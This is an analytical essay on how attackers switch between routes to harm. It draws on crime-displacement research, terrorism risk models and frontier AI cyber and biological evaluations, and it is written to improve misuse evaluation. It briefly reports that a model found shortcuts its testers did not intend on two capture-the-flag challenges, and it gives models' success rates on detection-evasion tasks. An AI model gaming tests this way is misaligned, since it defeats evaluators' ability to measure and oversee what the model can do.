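*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the immediate setting of a crime with measures such as locks, lighting and guards. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations that could reveal displacement or diffusion, and diffusion appeared in 27%. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare the size of the effects, when crime did move to other places, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

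These results are good evidence against the belief that blocking one crime merely moves it somewhere else. The 26% is a share of observations, not of prevented crimes, so it does not measure how many crimes moved in each one. Evaluators also find some kinds of displacement much more easily than others. They can compare police records for the next street, but they would probably miss a bicycle thief who takes up fraud in another city. The pooled figures are therefore better evidence about moves to nearby places than about changes of offence, which more closely resemble a change of route.

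### What makes one crime a substitute for another

In *Understanding Crime Displacement* (1987), Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke had already explained why displacement should vary so much. They argued that an offender chooses a particular crime for what it offers and demands, rather than acting on a general urge to offend that finds another outlet when the first is blocked. They called what a crime offers and demands its choice-structuring properties. For crimes that yield cash, these include the likely takings, knowledge of the method, the skill, planning and accomplices needed, the risk of arrest, the physical danger and whether the offender must confront a victim. The more of these properties two crimes share, the more likely an offender is to replace one with the other.

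Shoplifting and street robbery both bring in money, but a shoplifter who avoids confrontation won't see robbery as a replacement. A broad label such as "theft" hides this difference. The categories in a misuse evaluation may likewise group routes that are poor substitutes for each other and separate routes that would suit the same person.

Four conditions recur in this literature, and each makes a switch more likely.

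Attackers switch only if the alternative offers a similar payoff. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler use this to explain why attackers moved from hijackings to other kinds of hostage-taking. For the same reason, most hijackers bound for Cuba had nothing to switch to.

Attackers are also more likely to switch when the other route calls for similar skills. A group that already knows how to hold hostages and negotiate for their release can use that experience in a building as well as on a plane. An offender who would have to learn new skills is more likely to give up, or to look for a way around the obstacle on the route he knows. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, for example, attribute a new run of hijackings between 1978 and 1981 to attackers who had found ways past the detectors.

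To switch, an attacker must know that the alternative exists and have some idea of how well it works. The seventeen parachute hijackers tried their method only after news of Cooper's escape, and the attempts stopped after repeated failures. Diffusion of benefits also depends on what offenders believe, since it can arise when they wrongly think a measure covers more than it does.

Finally, switching has to be easy, as it is for a bicycle thief who only has to walk to the next station.

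These conditions fit the evidence, though none of the studies above measured all four separately and tested how well they predict a switch. An analyst can use them to judge which pairs of routes deserve attention, but not to estimate the probability that an attacker will switch.

### From frequent attacks to rare ones

Most misuse evaluations concern attacks that are rarer and technically harder than a kidnapping, so the first difficulty is a lack of data. Landes studied hijackings during what newspapers of the time called an epidemic, yet about half of the quarters in his data had none. When a kind of attack has seldom or never succeeded, researchers have no time series that could show attackers switching. Lum and colleagues attribute the shortage of good counterterrorism evaluations partly to the rarity of terrorist events and to official secrecy.

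The number of difficult attacks also changes more slowly. Enders and Sandler report that each kind of terrorist attack rises and falls in its own cycle, and that the cycles are longer for attacks with more complex logistics. After the US air raid on Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped within three months and returned to normal in about a year. Most of the increase was in threats, minor bombings and other events without casualties, while attacks that took more resources, such as hijackings, changed less. A researcher who looked only at those few months could miss a switch to a demanding route that attackers were still preparing.

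It is hard to say whether people who attempt rare attacks would switch more or less often than thieves do. Their skills and equipment are more specialized, which makes switching harder. But they may also plan for longer before committing, and care more about the goal than the method. The low rate of displacement in studies of ordinary crime is therefore weak evidence that a determined attacker would stay on his first route. The terrorism studies cover people with more similar motives, but most of their attacks were much easier to carry out.

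Nearly all of this research also concerns routes that became harder. A new AI model makes some routes easier, and a person whose usual method still works has less reason to look for another than someone whose method has just failed. The closest parallel in the terrorism literature is conciliation, in which a government rewards peaceful action to make it more attractive relative to violence. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler know of only one empirical study of whether conciliation works, and that study concerns Israel. They also point out that if peaceful action takes fewer resources, a group can have more left for everything, including violence.

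An AI model might supply two of the four conditions, skills and knowledge. Attackers with such help could switch more readily than the hijackers of the 1970s did, so past rates of switching may not be an upper limit. Until there is better evidence, an analyst can calculate the uplift twice, once for an attacker who never leaves his original best route and once for an attacker who switches freely. In Case 1 of the earlier example, the results are 0 and 15 percentage points.

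## Risk models in which the attacker chooses

Anyone who builds a risk model with several routes to harm has to decide how to represent the attacker's choice among them. Analysts can have experts estimate in advance how likely he is to take each route, or they can describe what he wants and knows and work out his choice from that. The two methods can favour different defences. US risk analysts argued over them for years after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. The same choice of method arises in quantitative models of AI misuse, which also rely on experts' estimates.

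### Chance or choice

A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on defence. DHS built its assessment on an event tree, a method with roots in nuclear reactor safety. An event tree starts from one event and splits at every stage into possible outcomes, each with a probability. Each path through the tree is a scenario. The analyst multiplies together the probabilities along each path and the harm at its end, then adds up the results for all the scenarios.

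In a reactor study, a stage might be the failure of a pump. In the DHS tree, 12 of the 17 stages were the attacker's choices, and experts assigned a probability to each option.

DHS asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) objected that DHS had treated decisions as random events. The council's committee preferred a decision tree, in which a person chooses the branch that serves him best at some of the branching points. The committee called this difference "fundamental, not semantic".

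For example, suppose an attack by Route A would do 10 units of damage and an attack by Route B would do 8, and experts estimate a 70% chance that the attacker takes Route A and a 30% chance that the attacker takes Route B. The event tree gives an expected damage of 9.4. A new defence then cuts the damage from Route A to 2. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected damage falls to 3.8, so the defence seems to prevent 5.6 units. In a decision tree, an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible takes Route A before the change and Route B after it. The damage falls from 10 to 8, so the defence prevents only 2 units.

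The committee found a similar problem in how DHS modeled the attacker. If scientists discovered that a weapon was far more harmful than they had thought, the probability that a terrorist would choose it would not change anywhere in the DHS tree. The committee argued that, for decisions this complex, the analysis should calculate the attacker's probabilities instead of taking them as inputs. It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected this and other faults.

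In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) illustrated the case by imagining experts using the same method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, multiplied them, and dismissed the risk as insignificant. This analogy is weaker than the committee's main argument, because any attack has a low probability if it is described in enough detail. Analysts therefore add up many scenarios, as DHS did for each biological agent.

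### An attacker who does his own research

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox took the criticism further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They criticised a common formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and its consequences. They argued that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker will know when he acts. Even well-trained, unbiased experts can recommend the wrong defence if they estimate that probability from what the defender knows today.

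In the main example, an attacker can carry out only one attack, by Route A or Route B. Both sides know that Route A succeeds 30% of the time and Route B 60%. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 on one route, or to 200,000 on each. The attacker cares only about the chance of success, which these defences don't change.

A conventional analyst predicts that the attacker will take Route B, and so spends the whole budget defending it. On that prediction, this defence would save an average of 540,000 lives (60% of 900,000), compared with 480,000 if the budget were split.

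Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether Route B will work. He takes Route B if it will, which is 60% of the time, and otherwise turns to Route A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only Route B still saves 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget now saves 576,000, of which 480,000 are saved when he takes Route B (60% × 800,000) and 96,000 when he turns to Route A (40% × 30% × 800,000).

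Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both routes and who prefers Route A if both would work. Their figures imply these average results:

| What the attacker can research | Chance of a successful attack | Deaths, Route B defended | Deaths, budget split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Route B | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both routes | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

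A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out doesn't know which row applies. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that means splitting the budget, because the worst result is then 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. But if the attacker does no research, splitting the budget leads to an extra 60,000 deaths.

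Research matters only if it can change which route the attacker chooses. If it could only move his estimate to 40% or 80% for Route B and to 25% or 35% for Route A, he would choose Route B whatever he learned, and the conventional analyst would be right.

One of Brown and Cox's conclusions doesn't follow from their numbers. They say the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both routes, because he then calls off the attack if neither would work. He does make fewer attempts, but he succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% when he can research nothing, even though neither route has become easier.

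### Misleading averages and published rankings

Their second example concerns displacement. The defender has records of past attacks by two routes, but doesn't know that some of the attackers were elite and the others much less skilled.

| Successful attacks | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
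| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often on Route B, which looks safer in the bottom row only because the elite have seldom used it. A defender who sees only that row protects Route A and expects attackers who move to Route B to fail more often. Instead, each group's success rate roughly doubles, assuming the rates hold after the move. The elite's rate on Route B comes from only eleven attacks, but the example still shows that a route's past success rate reflects who used it as well as how hard it is.

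Attackers may also read the defender's assessment. Brown and Cox imagine a published ranking of five attacks from most to least likely. One attacker avoids the top two, which he expects the defender to have prepared for, and the bottom two, which he thinks unlikely to work. He chooses the third, so publishing the ranking has made it wrong. Another attacker doesn't know what will work and chooses the attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would predict his choice as reliably as an expert one. Brown and Cox offer no evidence about how real attackers use such documents, so both cases are only possibilities.

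### The case for expert probabilities

Brown and Cox were replying to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the DHS method. Ezell and colleagues accepted that attackers adapt. They proposed that experts estimate the probabilities for a stated baseline of defences, motives and capabilities, then estimate them again after any new defence. In the example with 10 and 8 units of damage, experts who did this could move the probability from Route A to Route B and reach the same answer as the decision tree.

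They also pointed out that intelligence agencies have real but incomplete information about what terrorists want and do. An analyst who derives every choice from an assumed goal may leave that information out. Experts find it easier to judge which of two attacks is more likely than to give an absolute probability for a rare one. Probabilities are also clearer in numbers than in words. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

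Ezell and colleagues distinguished four kinds of model, because the analyst can treat the attacker's moves and the defender's moves each as either decisions or uncertain events. They thought each kind had advantages and none was the correct one.

Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack. Ezell also complained that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample disproves a general claim. This is logically correct, but it doesn't show how often the usual formula misleads in practice.

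Their main example doesn't rule out event trees either. An event tree gives the right answer there if the experts enter a 60% chance of an attack by Route B, which then always succeeds, and a 40% chance of an attack by Route A. The disagreement is over whether experts can supply such numbers without first modelling the attacker's decision. Brown and Cox doubt that they can, and cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that expert forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. That finding is a reason to distrust direct estimates, but it also applies to experts' opinions about an attacker's goals, which a decision model needs.

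Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Steven Bennett had managed the DHS programme, and Brown had co-written one of the alternatives in the committee's report.

### Defender, attacker, defender

Parnell, Smith and Moxley's *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2009) proposed a model in which the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees this and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage. Gregory Parnell had chaired the National Research Council's committee. An appendix to its report, Brown, Carlyle and Wood's *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, works through a model with the same three moves.

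The analyst enters the possible defences and their costs, the possible attacks, the expected damage for each combination of defence and attack, and how much each later response would reduce that damage. Solving the model gives the best defence for a given budget, the attacker's best reply to it, the defender's best response to that attack, and the damage that remains. The probability of each attack also comes from solving the model, rather than being an input.

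In the appendix's example, which uses invented numbers, the defender has the resources for only one of two defences. With neither defence, the damage would be 10 units on every route.

| Damage before the response | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Defence 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Defence 1 allows a response that reduces the damage from Route A by 1 unit. The attacker's best reply is still Route A, which does 9 units of damage.

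Defence 2 allows two responses. One reduces damage by 1 unit on each of Routes B and C, and the other reduces it by 2 units on Route B. In this model, the defender must commit to a response without knowing which route the attacker took, but can divide effort between the two. An equal split reduces the damage to 6.5 on each of Routes B and C, while the damage on Route A is 6. The attacker can therefore do no more than 6.5 units of damage, and his best reply is to choose Route B or Route C with equal probability. The model ranks Defence 2 first.

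A fixed forecast can reverse this ranking. Suppose experts expect the attacker to take Route A 10% of the time, Route B 60% and Route C 30%, whatever the defender does. The expected damage is then 6.0 with Defence 1 and at least 6.3 with Defence 2. Defence 1 looks better because it protects the route that the experts think most likely, but an attacker who can see Defence 1 would take Route A. A model in which the attacker chooses favours defences that leave no route largely undefended, even if they do less on the route that attackers seem to prefer.

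### When the attacker's aims are uncertain

To calculate the attacker's response, the analyst has to know the attacker's goals and beliefs. Standard game theory assumes that both sides know each other's goals and beliefs, and that both know this. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua consider this assumption unrealistic because terrorists and governments both try to conceal that information.

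In adversarial risk analysis, the defender describes this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the attacker's aims and beliefs. A computer draws thousands of possible attackers from the distribution and finds the best option for each one. If Route A is best for 30% of them, the defender estimates a 30% probability that the real attacker will choose it. The spread of choices comes from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker, not from how closely attackers follow the values of the routes, as in the logit model.

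Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the method with a government that must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The attacker doesn't know what the government will decide. There is an 80% chance that he is of a type that tries to hijack a plane in 84% of the simulations, and a 20% chance that he is of a type that tries in 39%, so the overall probability of an attempt is 75%. On a scale where higher is better for the government, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9.

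All these inputs are invented, but the example also shows that a decision may not require an accurate forecast. With the same scores for each outcome, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%, so the government could be badly wrong about the 75% and still decide correctly.

The attacker's choice depends on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks the defender expects of him, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua continue until the defender has no more information to add, then assume a probability distribution that favours no option. They advise checking whether the recommendation changes when that last assumption does. If it does, the defender needs more information.

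### The cost of assuming a well-informed attacker

Models in which the attacker chooses replace estimates of what he will do with assumptions about what he wants and knows, which are also hard to check. In a technical reply to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) called the proposed decision models worst-case planning because they assumed that a terrorist always knows which early choices will lead to the most damage. DHS said the US government could not always predict this, even with its own sophisticated models. A realistic decision model would need data on the consequences the terrorist expects, and DHS said no such data existed.

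The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes its three-move model as "very conservative", because the defender prepares for the worst possible attacks, and adds that good managers do the same. The report assumes that the attacker wants to maximize whatever the defender wants to minimize, and cites a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence. This assumption would not have fitted the hijackers who only wanted passage to Cuba.

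If the attacker has some other aim, the defender does no worse than the model predicts, provided the damage estimates are right. But the defender may have spent money on the wrong defence. In the three-route example, an attacker who insists on Route B does 5 units of damage against Defence 1 and at least 6 against Defence 2, the defence selected using the model.

Assuming a perfectly informed attacker is useful when an evaluator of AI misuse wants an upper limit on the chance of harm. If that attacker could not succeed with the model's help, neither could one with the same resources and less knowledge. But the assumption is a poor basis for measuring uplift, because it can raise the attacker's chance of success without the model as well as with it.

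With Brown and Cox's numbers, an attacker who can't tell whether Route B will work succeeds 60% of the time. If an AI model could find out for him, he would succeed 72% of the time, an uplift of 12 percentage points. An analyst who assumed that he knew from the start would put his chance at 72% with or without the model and report no uplift. To avoid this error, the analyst has to estimate separately what the attacker could find out with and without the model.

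## Choosing which routes to test

Modelling or testing an attacker's choice among routes requires a list of those routes. Cyber evaluators can start from catalogues that defenders keep. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names three that developers often use: MITRE ATT&CK; the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into consecutive stages; and STRIDE, which sorts threats into types. The Forum also advises developers to state which tools, skills and resources they assume an attack requires.

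No developer can test everything in such catalogues, and what they leave out determines which switches their tests can miss.

### Google DeepMind's four steps

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind chose which routes to test. The team argues that AI's main danger in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce what an attacker needs for stages that used to take a lot of time, money or rare skill. So they wanted to find those stages and measure how much of that time, money or skill a given model would save an attacker.

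They began by assembling a set of typical attacks. They studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of real breaches and a public database of major incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malicious software, denial of service (disrupting a service so that people can't use it), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting other people's communications), zero-day attacks (exploiting an unknown flaw), and two website attacks, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

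Unlike Routes A, B and C, these types can be stages of a single route. An attacker may use phishing to get into a network and malicious software to do the damage. The team itself lists a ransomware attack under phishing, although it classes ransomware as malicious software. An analyst who treated the seven types as rival routes would sometimes model the attacker as choosing between two types when the attack needs both.

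The team's second step was to look for bottlenecks. They divided attacks into the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, from researching the target to achieving the final objective. They then studied timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. They acknowledge that these estimates are subjective and depend on context.

Third, they chose tests for the bottlenecks. The company Pattern Labs supplied 50 capture-the-flag challenges, which it had kept private to keep the answers out of models' training data. Each challenge tested at least one skill that the team had linked to a bottleneck.

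The last step is to turn the results into a score for how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. The score is based on how long a task takes with the model, how often the model succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task on many targets. The team illustrates this with a grid for six of the seven attack types, shaded to show the potential saving at each stage. The test results are success rates, so converting them into cost savings takes further judgement.

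### From single tasks to whole attacks

The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the simplest, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success also varied with the skill a challenge tested.

| Skill group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | 11% |
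| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |
| Developing malicious software | 30% |
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. It solved only eleven challenges, so each percentage is based on a handful of successes. The team also suggests that the tasks in the last group may simply have required fewer long sequences of exact commands. But the table shows why the choice of stages matters. The team says cyber evaluators had given much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlooked evasion. Evaluators who did the same here would have tested the model where it was weakest and skipped evasion, where it did best.

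The scores are now out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results on the same challenges eight months later. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The company counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 10 to 200 attempts, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier model's 1 out of 12.

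Google DeepMind had expected the original challenges to become too easy and commissioned 13 new ones. Each simulates a whole attack with several stages, and together they cover all seven attack types. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The company concluded that the model had passed its early-warning threshold but had not reached the level at which it would expect severe additional harm.

The way the company counted successes may explain part of the gap between 11 out of 12 and 0 out of 13. A model that succeeds at a task once in 50 tries gets full credit if it has enough attempts. If an attack required four such tasks in a row, with no retries, the model would complete it about once in 6 million tries. The new challenges were also harder, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from having to link the stages.

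In 2026, evaluators have been using more realistic material. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reported testing a specialized model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, on CyberGym, a benchmark built from hundreds of vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, published in June, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored far higher than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development. Realistic tasks better represent the dangerous ones, but a benchmark of software flaws covers only the routes that depend on such flaws.

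### What happens when attackers leave the basket

Rodriguez and colleagues call their set of attacks a "basket of cyber goods" and compare it to the basket that statisticians use to measure inflation. By re-estimating the cost of the same attacks for each new model, evaluators could see how much cheaper AI was making them. Like the inflation measure, this one is subject to substitution bias, because attackers can switch to whichever attacks AI makes cheap, including ones outside the basket.

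The benchmark weights each route by how common it is in real attacks. Suppose 70% of attackers use Route A, 20% use Route B and 10% use Route C. A new model cuts the cost of Route C by 80% and has no effect on the others. The model scores 8%, which is the average saving weighted by past use. A year later, 60% of attackers use Route C. The evaluators update their weights, and the model's score rises to 48%, although its capabilities have not changed.

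To predict whether attackers will switch, the evaluators need the actual cost of each route, because neither percentage is enough. If an attack by Route A costs $10,000 and one by Route C used to cost $30,000, the 80% saving brings Route C down to $6,000, which gives attackers a reason to switch. If Route C used to cost $300,000, it still costs $60,000, and most attackers will stay with Route A, provided that both routes offer a similar reward.

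Bottlenecks can move too. Suppose Route A costs $1,000 for planning, $7,000 for acquisition and $2,000 for execution, and a model cuts the cost of acquisition to $1,000. The route now costs $4,000, and half of that is execution. If evaluators keep testing only acquisition, where the next model can save at most $1,000, they will miss a saving of up to $2,000 on execution.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind took some precautions against these problems. They chose attacks that AI seemed likely to help with, which makes the basket less dependent on past popularity. They also expect attackers to adapt, and they plan to keep updating the basket. But an update needs evidence of the new behaviour, and some of that evidence may never reach the evaluators. For example, one of their sources records how known hacking groups used Gemini. A group that switched from Gemini to another company's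 model would disappear from that record.

For the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, Google DeepMind also studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each case, one or two experts estimated the cost of every stage and how much of the stage AI could foreseeably automate. Choosing cases by damage keeps the many minor attacks from dominating the selection, but it still limits the list to routes that somebody has already used.

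### Classifying routes and watching what people do

Evaluators can also build a list of routes from categories instead of past cases. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, classifies possible misuse of AI in biology by threat actor, biological agent, method of acquisition and route to harm. The last category covers only the form the harm takes, so a complete route combines an entry from each of the four categories.

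The table has five kinds of actor, five of agent, four of acquisition and four of harm, which makes 400 combinations. Many make little sense, and a single combination can include several distinct plans. But it is easier to see what an evaluator has left out with the table than with a list of famous incidents. An analyst can also use the table to look for switches between routes, by changing one entry at a time and asking whether the same actor could manage the new combination.

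Righetti then builds a numerical model of a single scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people tries to cause an epidemic. He chose epidemics partly because they could kill more people than most other threats, and small groups partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. He suggests his estimate may be a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI, because it focuses on the spread of known skills and largely leaves out how AI could help the most skilled actors.

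Switching pulls the other way, since some people in the scenario might otherwise have caused similar harm by another route.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) starts with an AI system, X, and a malicious use, Y. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. Evaluators first check whether X can do Y at all, usually by asking experts to try. Next they measure how well X does Y, including how reliable, cheap and easy to use it is compared with other tools. After release, they look for evidence that people use X for Y.

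The framework starts with a list of uses. Goldstein and Sastry suggest five ways to make one: ask experts, study past misuse of related technology, review existing risk classifications, see what worries policymakers, and look for weak points in high-risk systems. They say the assessment can be no better than the ideas that go into it.

The framework differs from others in using its third stage to correct the list. Analysts record how people misuse a system, who does it and how often, any of which may differ from what the evaluators tested. Goldstein and Sastry give an example from the 1980s, when US officials worried that publishing encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police, so the officials had identified the right technology but misjudged who would misuse it and how.

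Observation has its own gaps. People try to hide misuse, so the cases that come to light may not be typical. A company can monitor requests to a model that runs on its own servers, but investigators looking for misuse of an open-weight model depend on sources such as criminal forums, leaked messages and interviews. Observation also comes too late for a harm that would be disastrous even once.

The framework pairs one system (X) with one use (Y), which limits what evaluators can learn about switching. At the performance stage, they compare X with other tools for Y, which covers an attacker who changes tools but not one who pursues the same goal through a different use. An evaluator could close this gap by defining Y as the harm itself instead of one way of causing it, but Y would then be much harder to test.

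### Stages that every route shares

An evaluator may be able to set an upper bound on all the routes without testing each one, for example when they share a step. The locked-out owner could rely on the neighbour, the caretaker or a tenant, but all three routes go through the front door, so none of them will work if the lock has jammed.

A shared stage is one that every known route to a goal must pass through, like a building's only door. Suppose Routes A, B and C all include a stage that attackers pass only 5% of the time, even with an AI model's help. If attackers on Route A pass all the other stages 60% of the time, they complete the route 3% of the time. If the model raised that 60% to 100%, they would complete it 5% of the time. The same 5% limit applies to Routes B and C, because multiplying 5% by the probability of passing the other stages cannot make it larger.

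Testing a shared stage can therefore provide the upper bound that an inability argument needs, without testing every route separately. The evaluator has to measure how well people can complete that stage with the model's help, because a figure from before the model existed doesn't establish the new upper bound.

The ceiling also applies to a single attempt. If passing is a matter of luck and each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of passing the stage at least once. If instead one attacker in 20 has the necessary skill and the others never will, repeated attempts don't help, and the ceiling stays at 5%. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only by letting the same people try again.

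Testing only the shared stage fails when AI opens a route that avoids it. Suppose Routes A and B include the stage and Route C does not, but nobody listed Route C because it was hopeless without AI. A new model raises the chance of success on Route C to 12%. The test of the stage still gives 5%, so the evaluator reports that as the ceiling when the true figure is 12%.

Defining the stage more broadly gives some protection against missing a route. For example, "getting past the outer wall" includes entry through the garage, which "opening the front door" leaves out. But a broader definition also covers more methods, and eventually testing the stage takes as much work as testing the routes separately.

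CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* applies similar reasoning to policy. It identifies two "critical choke points": safeguards on AI models and oversight of the companies that make genetic material to order. The first is a stage shared only by attackers who use a model with safeguards. At the second, companies check orders against lists of known dangerous agents. CSIS argues that fixed lists will probably miss future AI-generated designs that match nothing on them, though it considered such designs well beyond the most advanced systems at the time. An attacker with such a design would still have to go through this stage, but the check would no longer stop him.

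Evaluators may not find one stage hard enough to base the whole argument on. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said no single technical step would currently block every attempt at epidemic terrorism. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

Several moderately difficult shared stages can together produce a low ceiling. If attackers pass each of three such stages 40% of the time, no route can succeed more than 6.4% of the time. A model that removes one stage raises the ceiling to 16%, and one that removes two raises it to 40%. An evaluator who tested each stage separately and looked for a single decisive jump could underestimate a model that helps with several.

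### Thresholds that divide routes

The thresholds in developers' safety policies also group some routes together and separate others. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts by identifying capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk. According to its Gemini 3 Pro report, the company sets these levels by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and working out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need. This is efficient if the foreseeable routes are the ones that matter, but a model below the threshold could cause the same harm if an unforeseen route required less capability.

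Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic links CB-1 to making known weapons and treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, does not reach CB-2 either.

The two thresholds also assume different attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes the lower one as significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher one concerns whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The thresholds therefore pair less skilled attackers with known weapons and experts with novel ones.

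Real attackers need not keep to these pairings. An expert team that could attempt a novel weapon might settle for a known one if AI made that much easier. The team's goal would be the same, but a test for CB-2 would not measure the model's contribution. A finding that a model is below CB-2 therefore covers only novel weapons, and the model can still add to the risk from expert attackers by helping them with known ones.

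Anthropic has also changed its definition of the CB-2 threshold, and called the change a clarification. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, compares the old and new wordings in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old definition concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new one, a model reaches the threshold if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

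In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new wording a weakening. He objected that it assumes scarce expertise is "the only bottleneck that counts" and that a novel pathogen requires such expertise. On his reading, Anthropic had treated top-level expertise as a shared stage. If every route to a novel weapon depends on it, the new threshold captures the main danger and gives evaluators something more definite to test. But if AI could make up for missing expertise in another way, for example by letting a less talented team try many more ideas, the threshold could miss that route.

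A judgement from June 2026 shows that the wording matters. In the Claude Fable 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. Under the old wording, evidence of such uplift would seem to count more directly towards crossing the line.

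The tests used to make such judgements are also few and ageing. The MCNAIR reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one Anthropic introduced in May 2026. They urged the company to work with outside groups on new tests, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

### Routes missing from the list

Evaluators can test only the routes they have thought of, a limit that developers acknowledge to varying degrees. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic says it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Google DeepMind includes a safety margin in its judgements to allow for the limits of its threat modelling, and applies protections if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. To calculate how large this margin should be, evaluators would need some idea of how many routes they have missed.

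Evaluators could roughly estimate how many routes they have missed by using a method from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second. Similarly, two teams of evaluators could list routes separately and count how many appear on both lists. If one team lists 12 routes, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to think of. Teams with similar training will tend to miss the same unusual routes, which makes the estimate too low.

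Evaluators can overlook routes even in a small practice system that they designed and know every part of, and nobody knows the outside world that thoroughly. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven hard challenges, and on two of them it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google DeepMind's experts judged that these shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them the intended way.

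Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding and exploiting ways to cause harm. Otherwise, evaluators may find no dangerous use simply because they searched poorly. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

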